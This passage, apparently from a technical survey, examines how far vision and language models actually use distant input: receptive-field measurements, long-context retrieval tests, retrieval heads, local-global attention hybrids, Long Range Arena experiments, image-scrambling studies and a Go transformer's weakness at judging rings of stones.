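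The growth in area between the 20% and 50% thresholds also indicates the shape of each field. The area grows by a factor of 3.1 for a Gaussian and 2.5 for a field with equal influence everywhere. ConvNeXt's factor is 3.6, so its field is close to the Gaussian that Luo and colleagues derived. FFNet-3's factor is 2.6, so its field is nearly uniform. DeiT's factor is 6.6, which is consistent with strong influence from a central patch and weak influence from a broad area around it.

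FFNet-3 covers five times the area that ConvNeXt does, with kernels no larger than ConvNeXt's 7-by-7. The two networks have a similar number of blocks, but each FFNet-3 block has three convolutions that mix positions, while a ConvNeXt block has one. If the area grows in proportion to the number of these convolutions, as it does for a random walk, FFNet-3 should cover only about three times the area of ConvNeXt. The extra convolutions therefore probably explain only part of the difference.

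The enlarged images make some of these networks look more local than they are in normal use. Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B usually process images 224 pixels wide. If the rectangles are square, Swin's 50% area is about 194 pixels wide and would cover three quarters of such an image, while ConvNeXt's would be larger than the whole image. A field measured at one image size applies only roughly at another, but 3.6% clearly understates how much of an image Swin uses at the usual size.

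The enlargement may also explain why two of the sources disagree. Kim and colleagues' maps showed a wider field for Swin than for DeiT, whereas Yun and colleagues found Swin's field far narrower than DeiT's. Swin's last stage has one position for every 32 pixels in each direction. At a width of 224 pixels, this gives a 7-by-7 grid, which fits into a single attention window, so attention in the last stage is global. At 1,024 pixels, the grid is 32 by 32, and a window covers less than 5% of it.

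A wider receptive field did little to improve accuracy on ImageNet. FFNet-3 scored 83.9%, ConvNeXt-B 83.8% and Swin-B 83.5%. FFNet-3 has about half as many parameters as the other two, so its design is efficient, but the wide receptive field may not be the reason.

### Larger kernels, accuracy and shape

Designers of convolutional networks have also widened the receptive field directly by using larger kernels. After VGG, 3-by-3 kernels were the norm for years. In 2022, *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* introduced RepLKNet, whose kernels are 31 positions wide, and a later network used kernels 51 positions wide, according to *Expert-Like Reparameterization of Heterogeneous Pyramid Receptive Fields in Efficient CNNs* (2025).

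Some networks are designed to control the shape of the receptive field as well as its width. *Convolutional Networks with Oriented 1D Kernels* (2023) uses long, thin kernels. The original version stretched the field horizontally and vertically, and an augmented version made it round. *UniConvNet* (2025) combines kernels of 7, 9 and 11 positions so that the field grows but stays roughly Gaussian, with the most influence in the centre.

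The RepLKNet paper links a wide effective receptive field to greater reliance on shape. Image classifiers often rely on texture, and shape bias is the share of their decisions that follow an object's shape rather than its texture. RepLKNet had a much higher shape bias than Swin, while a version of RepLKNet with 3-by-3 kernels had a low shape bias, very close to an ordinary ResNet's. The paper concludes that shape bias depends on the effective receptive field rather than on whether a network uses attention. The comparison between kernel sizes supports this conclusion because the two versions share an architecture. The comparison with Swin is weaker evidence because the two networks also differ in how they mix information within the area they cover.

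Evidence that wider fields improve accuracy is mixed. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) reports that some convolutional networks have smaller fields than less accurate ones, because accuracy also depends on the number of channels, which doesn't affect field size. *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024), a follow-up to the RepLKNet paper, acknowledges that large kernels may look no better than small ones on ImageNet and recommends judging them on other tasks, such as those a pretrained network is later adapted to. That is reasonable if those tasks require more context, but it means ImageNet accuracy is poor evidence for the value of a wide field.

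*Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (2026) tested U-Nets that mark blood vessels in microscope images and photographs of the retina. Their accuracy levelled off at an average kernel size of about 3, and as the kernels grew, the networks used a shrinking share of the area within reach. Kernel size had no clear correlation with changes in either the effective receptive field or the overlap between predicted and true vessels. When the researchers dilated the kernels instead, accuracy on the retina photographs did not level off, so the result may depend on how a network gains its reach. Although vessels are long, they are easy to recognise from a small patch, and marking their pixels doesn't require knowing where they lead.

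A network can even pick up global structure and then lose it. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) scores each attention head of a vision transformer on how sensitive it is to the global arrangement of an image. In networks trained to classify, the scores rose to almost 100% in the early layers and then declined with depth, although every layer could attend to the whole image. The researchers suggest that the networks lose this information because keeping it does little to improve classification.

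## Measured reach in language models

A language model's context window is the number of tokens it can take as input. With full attention, any of those tokens can influence the next word, but *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) points out that a model does not necessarily use information from all of a long window. To measure how much it uses, researchers remove or alter distant text, hide a fact at different positions in the input, or ask questions that depend on several distant facts. A model can pass one kind of test and fail another, which partly explains why developers disagree about whether every layer needs full attention.

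### Removing text and hiding facts

The simplest test is to delete everything except the last $k$ tokens and measure how much worse the model predicts the next one. If its predictions stop improving once $k$ reaches 2,000, it gains nothing measurable from earlier text. Researchers can also shuffle the distant sentences instead of deleting them. If deletion makes predictions worse but shuffling doesn't, the model uses the distant text only for its general content.

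These tests usually report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which can hide a serious failure on a small share of tokens. If one token in 100 depends on text more than 2,000 tokens back, and deleting that text cuts the probability of the correct token to a seventh of its previous value, perplexity rises by only 2%.

*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) describes a related test inside the network, which let each attention operation read only its $N$ highest-ranked positions and found the $N$ at which the loss rose by 5%. This was about 12 for Gemma-2-9B and about 226 for Gemma-7B, an earlier model from the same family. Restricting only the first layer of Gemma-7B to 128 positions raised the loss by 71%, and restricting a single head in that layer raised it by 62%. The test counts positions regardless of distance, so Gemma-2-9B's 12 positions could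 be anywhere in the text.

Needle-in-a-haystack tests directly measure how far back a model can retrieve information. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains, the tester inserts a short answer (the needle) at a random place among irrelevant passages, then asks the question it answers. Varying the needle's depth and the text's length shows where retrieval fails. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives success rates of nearly 100% for its model at every length from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, although most of the model's layers use a window of only 128 tokens.

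### Why finding one fact is not integration

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, one passage contains the whole answer, so the model only has to match the question to that passage and copy from it. A question requires integration when no single passage contains the answer. For example, one page might state that Anna's locker number is two lower than Ben's, and another, 50,000 tokens later, that Ben's is 40. A model that can find either sentence on request may still fail to work out that Anna's is 38.

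Finding several needles in a long text still takes only a separate lookup for each one. Better tests require a model to identify the most common words in a long text, which means counting across all of it, or to solve arithmetic problems whose relevant quantities are scattered among irrelevant ones.

The same model can score very differently on different long-context tests. Xiaomi's team trained a 32-billion-parameter model with full attention in every layer and tested it on contexts of up to about 32,000 tokens. It scored 89.4 on RULER, a set of synthetic tests that mostly measure retrieval, but only 12.3 on GSM-Infinite, which uses long arithmetic problems. Distance may not explain all of the gap, because the model was already weak at arithmetic. Before its long-context training, it scored only 34.2 on GSM8K, a test of short arithmetic problems.

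Retrieval errors also compound. If a model finds each of five facts 95% of the time, independently, it finds all five only 77% of the time, and even perfect reasoning could not raise its score above that. To isolate the combining step, a tester would have to score each lookup separately and ask the same questions with the facts side by side. If a model finds every fact but answers correctly only when the facts are adjacent, its problem is specifically with long-range integration.

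### Probing the final token across architectures

Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, compared 21 pretrained models, including transformers, state-space models and hybrids. They counted several related recurrent designs as state-space models. They gave each model a text followed by a question, then trained a linear probe at every layer to identify where in the text the answer was from the activations at the final token.

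One task was to find the value of one key in a list of 35 key-value pairs. The other was to answer an ordinary question from 13 documents, one of which contained the answer. The table gives the accuracy at each model's best layer when the answer was in the middle of the text.

| Models | Key-value retrieval | Multi-document questions |
|---|---|---|
| State-space models | 40.7% | 15.2% |
| Transformers | 88.2% | 51.7% |
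| Hybrids | 98.2% | 43.2% |
| Chance | 9.1% | 14.3% |

When the answer was at the end of the text, all three groups averaged over 90%, except the hybrids on documents, which averaged 87.5%. State-space models therefore had the most trouble with earlier text, and on documents they did barely better than chance when the answer was in the middle.

The limit on copying through a fixed-size state does not explain this result. In the original version of the key-value task, each key and value is a random 128-bit string, so 35 pairs hold 8,960 bits. A state of only 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each could hold about seven times as much.

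Hoang and colleagues point to how a state-space model reads its state. In Mamba2, one of the models they tested, the weight of input $j$ in the output at position $t$ is

$$T_{t,j}=\Delta_j\,\langle c_t,b_j\rangle\prod_{u=j+1}^{t}a_u ,$$

where $\Delta_j$ and $b_j$ control how the model writes the input into the state, $c_t$ controls how it reads the state, and each $a_u$ is the share of the state that survives one update. If every $a_u$ is 0.999, an input keeps 37% of its weight after 1,000 tokens. At 0.99, it keeps 0.004%. Decay can't be the whole explanation, though, because it would weaken the beginning of the text most, whereas the gap between transformers and state-space models was concentrated in the middle.

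The models also differed in training data and size, so the averages do not isolate the effect of architecture. The closest comparison is between three models of similar size trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. These figures are averages over all answer positions.

| Model | Type | Key-value retrieval | Multi-document questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2-2.7B | State-space | 79.8% | 44.6% |
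| Mamba2Attn-2.7B | Hybrid | 99.9% | 58.8% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 99.8% | 63.9% |

Adding attention layers to Mamba2 closed the gap on key-value pairs and most of the gap on documents, so attention probably accounts for much of the difference between the groups. But the groups overlap, since RWKV-7, a recurrent model, reached 85.4% on key-value pairs and GPT-Neo-2.7B, a transformer, reached 82.1%.

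These probe accuracies do not show how often the models would have answered correctly. A recurrent model could store a key's value without recording the pair's position in the list, and the probe would then miss information that the model can use. Conversely, Hoang and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers encoded the location of the answer but did not use it in their output. In all the models, accuracy peaked before the last layer, and the transformers' average on key-value pairs fell from 94.2% at the best layer to 78.3% at the last. Both tasks involve locating a single answer, so even a perfect score would be evidence of retrieval rather than integration.

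### The attention heads that retrieve distant text

In transformers, a small share of the heads seems to do most of the long-distance retrieval. Wu and colleagues, who discovered these retrieval heads, identified them with needle-in-a-haystack tests. While the model writes out the needle, a head counts as copying a token if its highest attention weight falls on that same token in the original needle. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) gives the resulting score as

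$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{\text{needle tokens copied by head }h}{\text{all needle tokens}} .$$

A head that copies eight tokens of a ten-token needle has a retrieval score of 0.8. According to *DySCO* (2026), retrieval heads typically make up less than 5% of all heads, which would be at most 51 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B.

The score shows only where a head attends, while switching heads off gives stronger evidence of whether the model relies on them. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports Wu and colleagues' finding that masking retrieval heads sharply reduced factual accuracy on long texts, while masking other heads did not. Most other heads attend locally, so some inference systems save memory by keeping the full context only for retrieval heads.

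Retrieval heads differ from induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. If "Anna Smith" appears early in a text and "Anna" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Anna" and makes "Smith" more likely as the next token. A retrieval head uses the meaning of a question to find and copy a passage that answers it, even if the two share no such pattern.

Copying is too narrow a criterion for integration because it can miss heads that help the model paraphrase a passage or reason about it. The score used to identify query-focused retrieval heads instead measures how strongly each head attends from the question to the relevant text, whether or not the model copies that text. This criterion captures more of the heads that could contribute to integration, but a high score does not show that the model combines the information those heads retrieve.

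Two models that connect the same positions can differ in how well they use distant text. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* compares models with the same number of attention parameters and finds that those with fewer, wider heads retrieve information better from long texts. After repeating the long-text training with the attention weights frozen, the researchers concluded that wider heads help because the embeddings and feed-forward layers can adapt to them better.

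### Mixing local and global layers in Gemma 3

Many developers use full attention in only some layers to reduce the storage that keys and values take up, which leaves fewer places where distant information can enter. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes Google's Gemma 3 models, which have five sliding-window layers for every global layer, each with a window of 1,024 tokens. At a length of 128,000 tokens, this pattern needs about 17% of the storage that full attention in every layer would need. Five local layers in a row can carry information at most 5,115 tokens, so anything much farther away depends on the global layers.

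The Gemma team tested ratios of up to seven local layers per global layer and found almost no effect on perplexity. In two smaller models, the team also shortened the window considerably without raising perplexity. These experiments show that models with this design predict ordinary text well, but as the earlier example illustrates, a loss of long-range retrieval would hardly affect perplexity.

The finished models performed worse on longer inputs. The table shows their RULER scores before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

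| Model | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 12B, pretrained | 90.6 | 80.7 |
| 12B, instruction-tuned | 80.3 | 57.1 |
| 27B, pretrained | 85.9 | 72.9 |
| 27B, instruction-tuned | 91.1 | 66.0 |

Google did not publish scores for an otherwise identical model with only global layers, so the local layers may not be the cause. Google also pretrained the models mostly on 32,000-token sequences and moved to 128,000 tokens only at the end. Instruction tuning leaves the architecture unchanged, yet it lowered the 12B model's score at 128,000 tokens by 23.6 points. Training can therefore affect how well a model uses distant text at least as much as many architectural changes do.

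*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) measured how often attention takes extreme values in Gemma 3, which mixes local and global layers, and in Llama 3, which has only global layers. As the context grew, extreme values became more prominent in Gemma 3 and less prominent in Llama 3. The paper warns that the models also differ in size, training and tokenization, so the mix of layers may not be the cause.

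### Shorter windows with better results

Xiaomi's finished MiMo-V2-Flash has 39 sliding-window layers and 9 global ones. On their own, the sliding-window layers could together carry information at most 4,953 tokens. To choose the window size, the team trained versions of the 32-billion-parameter model with the same data and number of training steps, then compared them on four long-context benchmarks.

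| Attention | GSM-Infinite | NoLiMa | RULER at 32K | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All global | 12.3 | 49.7 | 89.4 | 32.5 |
| Hybrid, 128-token window | 17.3 | 51.2 | 89.4 | 34.4 |
| Hybrid, 512-token window | 17.2 | 38.5 | 84.7 | 19.6 |

NoLiMa uses needles that share few words with the question. In MRCR, the model must reproduce one of several similar passages from a long conversation. The hybrid with the shorter window matched or beat full attention on all four tests. The longer window lowered three of the scores, with MRCR falling by nearly 13 points.

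Xiaomi's team suggests that a very short window forces the model to handle distant information in its global layers, whereas a longer one lets the local layers handle some of it, which they do poorly. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) also reports that longer windows hurt performance on long texts, in this case in models that combine sliding windows with recurrent layers. With a short window, the model cannot rely on attention for long-range retrieval, so it learns to make better use of the recurrent state. Varying the window at random during training improved results on both short and long texts.

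Xiaomi's comparison with full attention is less controlled than its comparison between windows, because both hybrids in the table include an attention sink, which the all-global model apparently lacks. The sink is a learned score whose exponential is added to the denominator of the softmax. Without it, the attention weights must sum to one, even when a head's window contains nothing useful. If three tokens all score 0, each gets a weight of 0.33, but a sink of 2 reduces each weight to 0.10. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 128-token hybrid scored 54.9 without the sink and 58.3 with it, compared with 57.3 for full attention. Some of the hybrid's advantage on long texts may therefore come from the sink.

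The placement of the full-attention layers matters too. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) compared several ratios in billion-parameter models with a 512-token window. Spreading the full-attention layers through the middle of the network worked better overall than putting them all at the start or the end. Those tests measured prediction loss and general accuracy, so the best arrangement for retrieving distant facts could differ.

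A model can also select local or global attention for each token. *LoGo* (2026) does this and reports better recall and higher RULER scores at 32,000 tokens than hybrids that assign whole layers to one type, with the same total amount of global attention. A variant with fully separate weights for the local and global branches improved perplexity but not recall, which is another reason not to judge reach by perplexity alone.

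### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax went in the opposite direction. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes a design with full attention in every eighth layer and linear attention, which stores a fixed-size state, in the others. For a later model, M2, MiniMax returned to full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision in October 2025 in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

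According to Sun, the earlier hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, including LongBench, a test of long-text understanding. At a larger scale, it had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where each step depends on the result of an earlier one. The team then developed tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not be sure that the tests would still predict real performance in a larger model. Sun also cites engineering problems unrelated to reach, such as linear attention's sensitivity to low-precision arithmetic.

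MiniMax has not published figures for the multi-hop deficits. One plausible cause is that each hop to a distant token needs a layer that can reach it. A network with full attention in one of every eight layers has far fewer chances to make such hops in sequence, although its linear layers can also carry some distant information.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports a separate experiment with sliding windows. The team tried several ratios of local to full-attention layers and continued to train the hybrids for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The published table compares one hybrid with full attention but does not give that hybrid's ratio or window size.

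| Test | Full attention | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Common words, 32K | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Several needles, 32K | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Common words, 128K | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Several needles, 128K | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translation into English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Translation from English | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The translation tests use Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, and the model must work from a grammar book in its prompt. At 128,000 tokens, the hybrid lost 6 points on finding separate needles and 18 on identifying common words, which requires evidence from the whole text. This pattern would be expected if having fewer global layers hurt integration more than retrieval, but the two tests also differ in difficulty. The ties at 32,000 tokens are not very informative because both models scored close to the maximum.

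After fine-tuning, full attention led on seven of twelve benchmarks, the hybrid led on four, and they tied on one. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka considers this more mixed than a simple win for full attention. Results differed even between two versions of the same customer-service test, where the hybrid gained 5.2 points on retail tasks and lost 11.5 on telecom tasks. MiniMax reports that the losses were concentrated in tasks longer than 32,000 tokens.

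MiniMax and Xiaomi may disagree partly because they made their hybrids differently. Xiaomi trained its hybrids from the start, while MiniMax converted a model already trained with full attention. Sun reports that retrieval and induction heads form early in pretraining and that later training can hardly change them. If retrieval heads were spread evenly over the layers, converting five out of six layers to sliding windows would restrict about five sixths of them to nearby tokens. A model that starts as a hybrid can instead develop these heads in its global layers. MiniMax considered keeping the important heads global, but found it nearly impossible to identify them all.

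The companies also tested different lengths. Xiaomi compared its model with full attention up to about 32,000 tokens, where MiniMax saw only small and mixed differences. So the results do not directly contradict each other, and MiniMax's experiment is better evidence about converting a trained model than about hybrids in general. Attention sinks probably do not explain MiniMax's losses, since the team tried adding sink tokens and Sun rules out sinks as the cause.

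### Linear attention in Kimi Linear and later models

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest published result for a hybrid. The model has 48 billion parameters and no sliding window, and its linear layers learn what to overwrite in their state. It has 20 linear layers and 7 full-attention layers, about 3 to 1, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

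Zhang and colleagues trained this hybrid and a full-attention model on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. *Kimi Linear* reports that the hybrid scored 84.3 on RULER at 128,000 tokens and the full-attention model scored 81.3. A third model, which used an earlier kind of linear layer called Gated DeltaNet, scored 80.5, so the score depends on the type of linear layer as well as the ratio of linear to full-attention layers. The team reports that the hybrid did better than full attention on every task they evaluated.

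The hybrid's lead was even larger on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test with contexts of about 4,000 tokens, where it scored 51.0 against 47.2. Much of its advantage on long texts may therefore come from being a better model overall rather than from using distant tokens better. The RULER average also does not separate retrieval from integration, and MiniMax's experience suggests that some weaknesses appear only at a larger scale.

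Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi Linear, has since used nearly the same ratio in a much larger model. SGLang's *Kimi K3* lists 69 linear and 24 full-attention layers, 2.8 trillion parameters and a million-token window. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models also use three linear layers for every full-attention layer. One version of Google's Gemma 4 keeps the 5-to-1 pattern, with 25 sliding-window and 5 global layers, but Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* points out that Google published no ablation separating the effects of architecture and training. MiniMax is also moving away from full attention again, with a new sparse attention mechanism in its upcoming M3 model, according to VentureBeat.

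## Experiments that change the architecture and keep the task

Comparing published language models rarely shows what caused a difference in long-range ability, because the models differ in data, size and training as well as architecture. Changing the architecture while keeping the task the same is a better test. If a network with a longer reach succeeds where another fails, reach may be the reason, but if both fail in the same way, something else is probably the cause. Researchers have run such experiments on line tracing, object recognition, Go and image generation.

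### Tracing a path through a row of pixels

*Long Range Arena* (2020) introduced a benchmark of the same name and used it to compare ten transformer variants that need less computation. One of its tasks is Pathfinder, the path-tracing test that Linsley and colleagues introduced. The benchmark feeds each 32-by-32 image to the network as a single row of 1,024 pixels, with no information about the original layout. A pixel's right-hand neighbour is one place away in this row, and the neighbour below is 32 places away. A harder version, Path-X, uses 128-by-128 images, which become rows of 16,384 pixels.

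Guessing gives 50% on both tasks. In the original experiments, an ordinary transformer scored 71.4% on Pathfinder and did no better than chance on Path-X. In 2022, a state-space model called S4 scored 94.2% on Pathfinder and 96.4% on Path-X. The gap looked like strong evidence about architecture, and developers of new designs cited the transformers' poor scores as a main reason for their work. Those scores are odd, though, because full attention can directly connect any two positions in the input.

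Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, tested whether the transformers had learned too little from the labels. Before training a network to classify, they pretrained it on the same images, for example by hiding half the pixels and having it predict them. Pretraining adds no new images but gives the network much more to learn from, since each Pathfinder image has one yes-or-no label and 512 hidden pixels. They first repeated the 2020 experiment with the original model sizes, then tried larger transformers with rotary embeddings, a position code that makes attention scores depend on the distance between two positions.

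| Model | Training | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2020 size | Labels only | 71.4% | Chance |
| Transformer, 2020 size | Pretrained | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Larger transformer, rotary | Labels only | 76.6% | 84.7% |
| Larger transformer, rotary | Pretrained | 94.2% | 93.0% |
| S4 | Labels only | 94.2% | 96.4% |
| S4 | Pretrained | 94.9% | 96.9% |

When trained only on labels, the larger transformer scored 17.6 points below S4 on Pathfinder and 11.6 points below it on Path-X. Pretraining both models reduced these gaps to 0.8 and 4.0 points. The 2020 comparison therefore mostly measured how well each architecture learns from labels alone.

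Amos and colleagues trained the label-only models until they stopped improving, and pretraining still helped when both versions used the same total computation. Extra computation therefore does not explain the gains. The pretraining data seems to matter more. A 70-million-parameter Pythia model pretrained on ordinary text scored 80.1% on Pathfinder, compared with 74.3% for the same model with random initial weights.

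Pretraining explains only part of the improvement on Path-X. The larger transformer reached 84.7% from labels alone, where the 2020 transformer had been at chance. Amos and colleagues had changed both its size and its position code, so we can't tell which change raised the accuracy. They had also shortened the range of its attention to save computation, by splitting each Path-X image into four blocks of 32 rows and letting each block attend only to itself and its neighbours. Information from the top block needs three layers to reach the bottom one, but the pretrained network still scored 93.0%.

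On longer sequences, the computational resources that attention requires become a separate limit. On images of 256 by 256 pixels, pretraining raised S4's accuracy from 67.8% to 87.1%, but the transformer required too many resources to run.

State-space models also differ widely among themselves. *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025) lists Pathfinder scores from 80.2% to 95.1% for five of them, although each can carry information across the whole row. Some of this spread may come from the experiments rather than the designs. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that the original papers do not report model sizes for this benchmark, and that some models read the row in one direction while others read it in both.

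### How much of the benchmark is long-range

In *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) asked whether the benchmark's tasks need long-range information. They trained convolutional networks with different kernel sizes and compared them with MEGA, a model that combines attention with moving averages and had the best results at the time.

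| Kernel size | Text classification | Image classification | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.0% | 46.6% | 51.8% |
| 11 | 90.6% | 64.5% | 51.6% |
| 31 | 89.3% | 79.8% | 51.2% |
| 61 | 85.4% | 83.6% | 72.3% |
| MEGA | 90.4% | 90.4% | 96.0% |

The text task is to classify a film review of up to 4,000 characters as positive or negative. A four-layer model with a kernel of 5 reaches only eight characters to each side of each position, but it scores within 1.5 points of MEGA. A high score on this task is therefore no evidence that a model can use distant text.

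Short-range networks do worse on Pathfinder than on any other task in the benchmark. At size 61 the score is 72.3%, less than halfway from chance to MEGA's score, although Miralles-González and colleagues describe the results for that size as close to the best on every task.

Even here, the larger kernel may help mainly by covering vertical neighbours together, rather than by reaching farther. Vertical neighbours in the image are 32 places apart in the flattened sequence, so a kernel of size 61 can cover both at once but one of size 31 cannot. With six layers, the networks with kernel sizes 31 and 61 can reach about 3 and 6 rows up and down, both well short of the full image. Two-dimensional kernels would separate the two explanations, but the benchmark does not allow them.

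Miralles-González and colleagues also matched the best published results with transformers that had no separate pretraining phase. They trained on altered copies of the images and, for text, added a second prediction task. Rotary embeddings were critical to this result, which they attribute partly to the embeddings' bias toward nearby positions. Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers*, likewise narrowed the gap by building a bias toward smooth, local patterns into attention. The early transformers could reach every pixel, but they had to learn which pixels belonged together from a limited number of labelled images. Architecture still mattered, since S4 did well without pretraining, but it affected how easily the networks learned the task rather than which pixels they could connect.

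### Classifying images from small patches

Experiments on image classifiers can instead reduce the range over which the network combines information. BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, are convolutional networks whose last-layer receptive fields cover only a small patch of the image. They add up the evidence from each patch, so they cannot use how the patches are arranged. If BagNets classify photographs nearly as well as ordinary networks do, ordinary networks may also be ignoring the arrangement.

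In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) accept that networks with small receptive fields can perform nearly as well as ordinary ones on ImageNet, but question whether they work the same way. They built five versions of a residual network, with receptive fields of 11, 23, 47, 95 and 227 pixels, for images 224 pixels wide. They trained each version on ImageNet, on about 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and on about 75,000 line drawings of 125 kinds of object.

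Larger receptive fields improved accuracy on both of the smaller datasets, with diminishing returns, and helped much more with drawings than with animals. This makes sense because a small patch of fur can identify an animal, while a short stretch of pencil line could belong to many different objects. Larger fields also require larger kernels and therefore more parameters, so Farahat and colleagues widened the small-field networks until they had as many parameters as the largest, which improved accuracy only slightly.

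A larger field could still help without the network using the arrangement of parts, for instance by gathering the same local evidence in a better way. To test this, Farahat and colleagues froze each trained network and attached a second one, whose receptive field covered the whole image, to its last layer. They then compared four versions:

| Second network | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Convolutions that combine neighbouring positions | Large gain on drawings for small-field networks, small gain on photographs |
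| Convolutions of size 1, which combine nothing | Slight gain |
| First version, trained with positions shuffled in one fixed order | Smaller gain on drawings for fields of 11 and 23, none on photographs |
| First version, with positions shuffled at random after training | Strong loss on drawings, weak loss on animals |

The third version is the most informative about reach. Shuffling positions in a fixed order removes no information, and the second network can still reach every position. But its first convolutions now combine parts that were far apart in the image, and most of the benefit disappears. The network evidently needs neighbouring parts of the image to be close together in its input, as the Pathfinder networks may have needed with neighbouring rows.

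The fourth version has a weakness, because any network may fail on inputs that are very different from its training data. Farahat and colleagues therefore also shuffled positions only among near neighbours, which reduced accuracy much less. This supports their view that the overall arrangement matters, although a local shuffle also keeps the input closer to the training data.

ImageNet as a whole falls between the animals and the drawings because its classes vary so much. For each class, Farahat and colleagues divided the score after random shuffling by the score before it. With the 11-pixel network as the base, this ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 across ImageNet classes, but only from 0.61 to 0.96 across animals. Shuffling had some of its smallest effects on zebras, brain coral and rapeseed fields, and some of its largest on water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts. An average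 over 1,000 classes can hide many that depend on arrangement, which is one reason BagNets' overall score is weak evidence of how ordinary networks work.

The networks' activations support the same conclusion. Farahat and colleagues measured which pairs of images each network represents as similar. The smaller a network's field, the less its pattern of similarities resembled that of the 227-pixel network. Adding the second network reduced the difference, especially for drawings.

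The distances are still modest. Even on drawings, receptive fields wider than 47 pixels helped little, and a square 47 pixels wide covers only 4.4% of the image. Farahat and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on parts of intermediate size rather than on an object's complete outline.

A final test seems to support this but is harder to interpret. Farahat and colleagues cropped each image repeatedly to find the smallest piece that a network could still classify, and networks with large fields could classify smaller pieces. They take this as evidence that large-field networks learn more reliable features. However, they enlarged every piece to 224 pixels before testing it. When a piece 56 pixels wide is enlarged this much, an 11-pixel field spans less than 3 pixels of the original image. The small-field networks may have failed on small pieces partly because the enlargement reduced how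 much of the original image each field covered.

### A Go program with attention

Changing the architecture changed the result in the classification experiments, but mostly did not in Go. KataGo, which plays far better than any human, can misjudge a large group of stones that forms a ring and lose the whole group. Other strong programs have the same weakness, and most of them use convolutional networks. According to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), KataGo's developer suggested that the convolutions may have learned to judge whether a group is alive (safe from capture) with a local algorithm that fails on larger groups.

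A local rule of this kind could work well as long as no group forms a ring. As the four bar figures showed, when a group encloses a hole, adding up local evidence cannot distinguish one connected group from several. Attention does not have to rely on local evidence.

To test the suggestion, Tseng and colleagues followed a training recipe similar to KataGo's but replaced the convolutional network with a 16-layer vision transformer. The transformer learned only from games against itself, so it could not have picked up the weakness by imitating a convolutional program. The researchers estimate that it plays at top human level with 32,768 visits per move (visits measure how much a program searches before choosing a move), and it won two of three games against professionals.

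It still misjudged rings. With 65,536 visits per move, it lost 78% of its games to an adversary, a program trained to exploit this weakness, that had been fine-tuned against it. With 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games to an earlier adversary developed against KataGo. Amateurs can beat that earlier adversary, so even these few losses can't be due to generally weak play.

The transformer also misjudged rings on boards of 11 by 11 points, which have a third as many points as the standard board, so distance is unlikely to explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause and suspect self-play training, or deep learning in general. If large rings seldom arise in self-play games, neither a transformer nor a convolutional network is likely to learn a rule that handles them.

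They add that a much deeper transformer or some other architecture might still solve the problem. This matters because following a group around the board is a connectivity problem, which requires depth as well as reach. The construction in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* would need 32 layers for the 121 points of the small board and 36 for the 361 points of the standard one. A shallower solution might fit into 16 layers, but no theorem guarantees it. The experiment rules out the claim that attention alone fixes the problem, but a lack of depth could still contribute to the failure.

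Lack of experience with rings cannot be the entire cause either, at least for convolutional networks. KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and a few tenths of a percent of its training games now start from them. A version from May 2024 still lost 56% of games to a new adversary at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which 18% of its games were against programs that exploit rings. It learned to beat each of those programs but still lost to new variations of the same attack, even though the variations look much alike to a person.

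The missing experiment is to train a transformer and a convolutional network on the same large set of ring positions. If only the transformer learned a rule that covers new rings, that would show that architecture matters. Tseng and colleagues report that a hybrid of convolution and attention, built by Wu and colleagues in 2024, played better than a convolutional network of similar size and handled a set of ring positions more reliably, although it was still vulnerable. This result hints that architecture may matter, but the comparison used a fixed set of positions, so it does not show how the hybrid would do against an adversary adapted to it.

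### Predicting the output of an image generator

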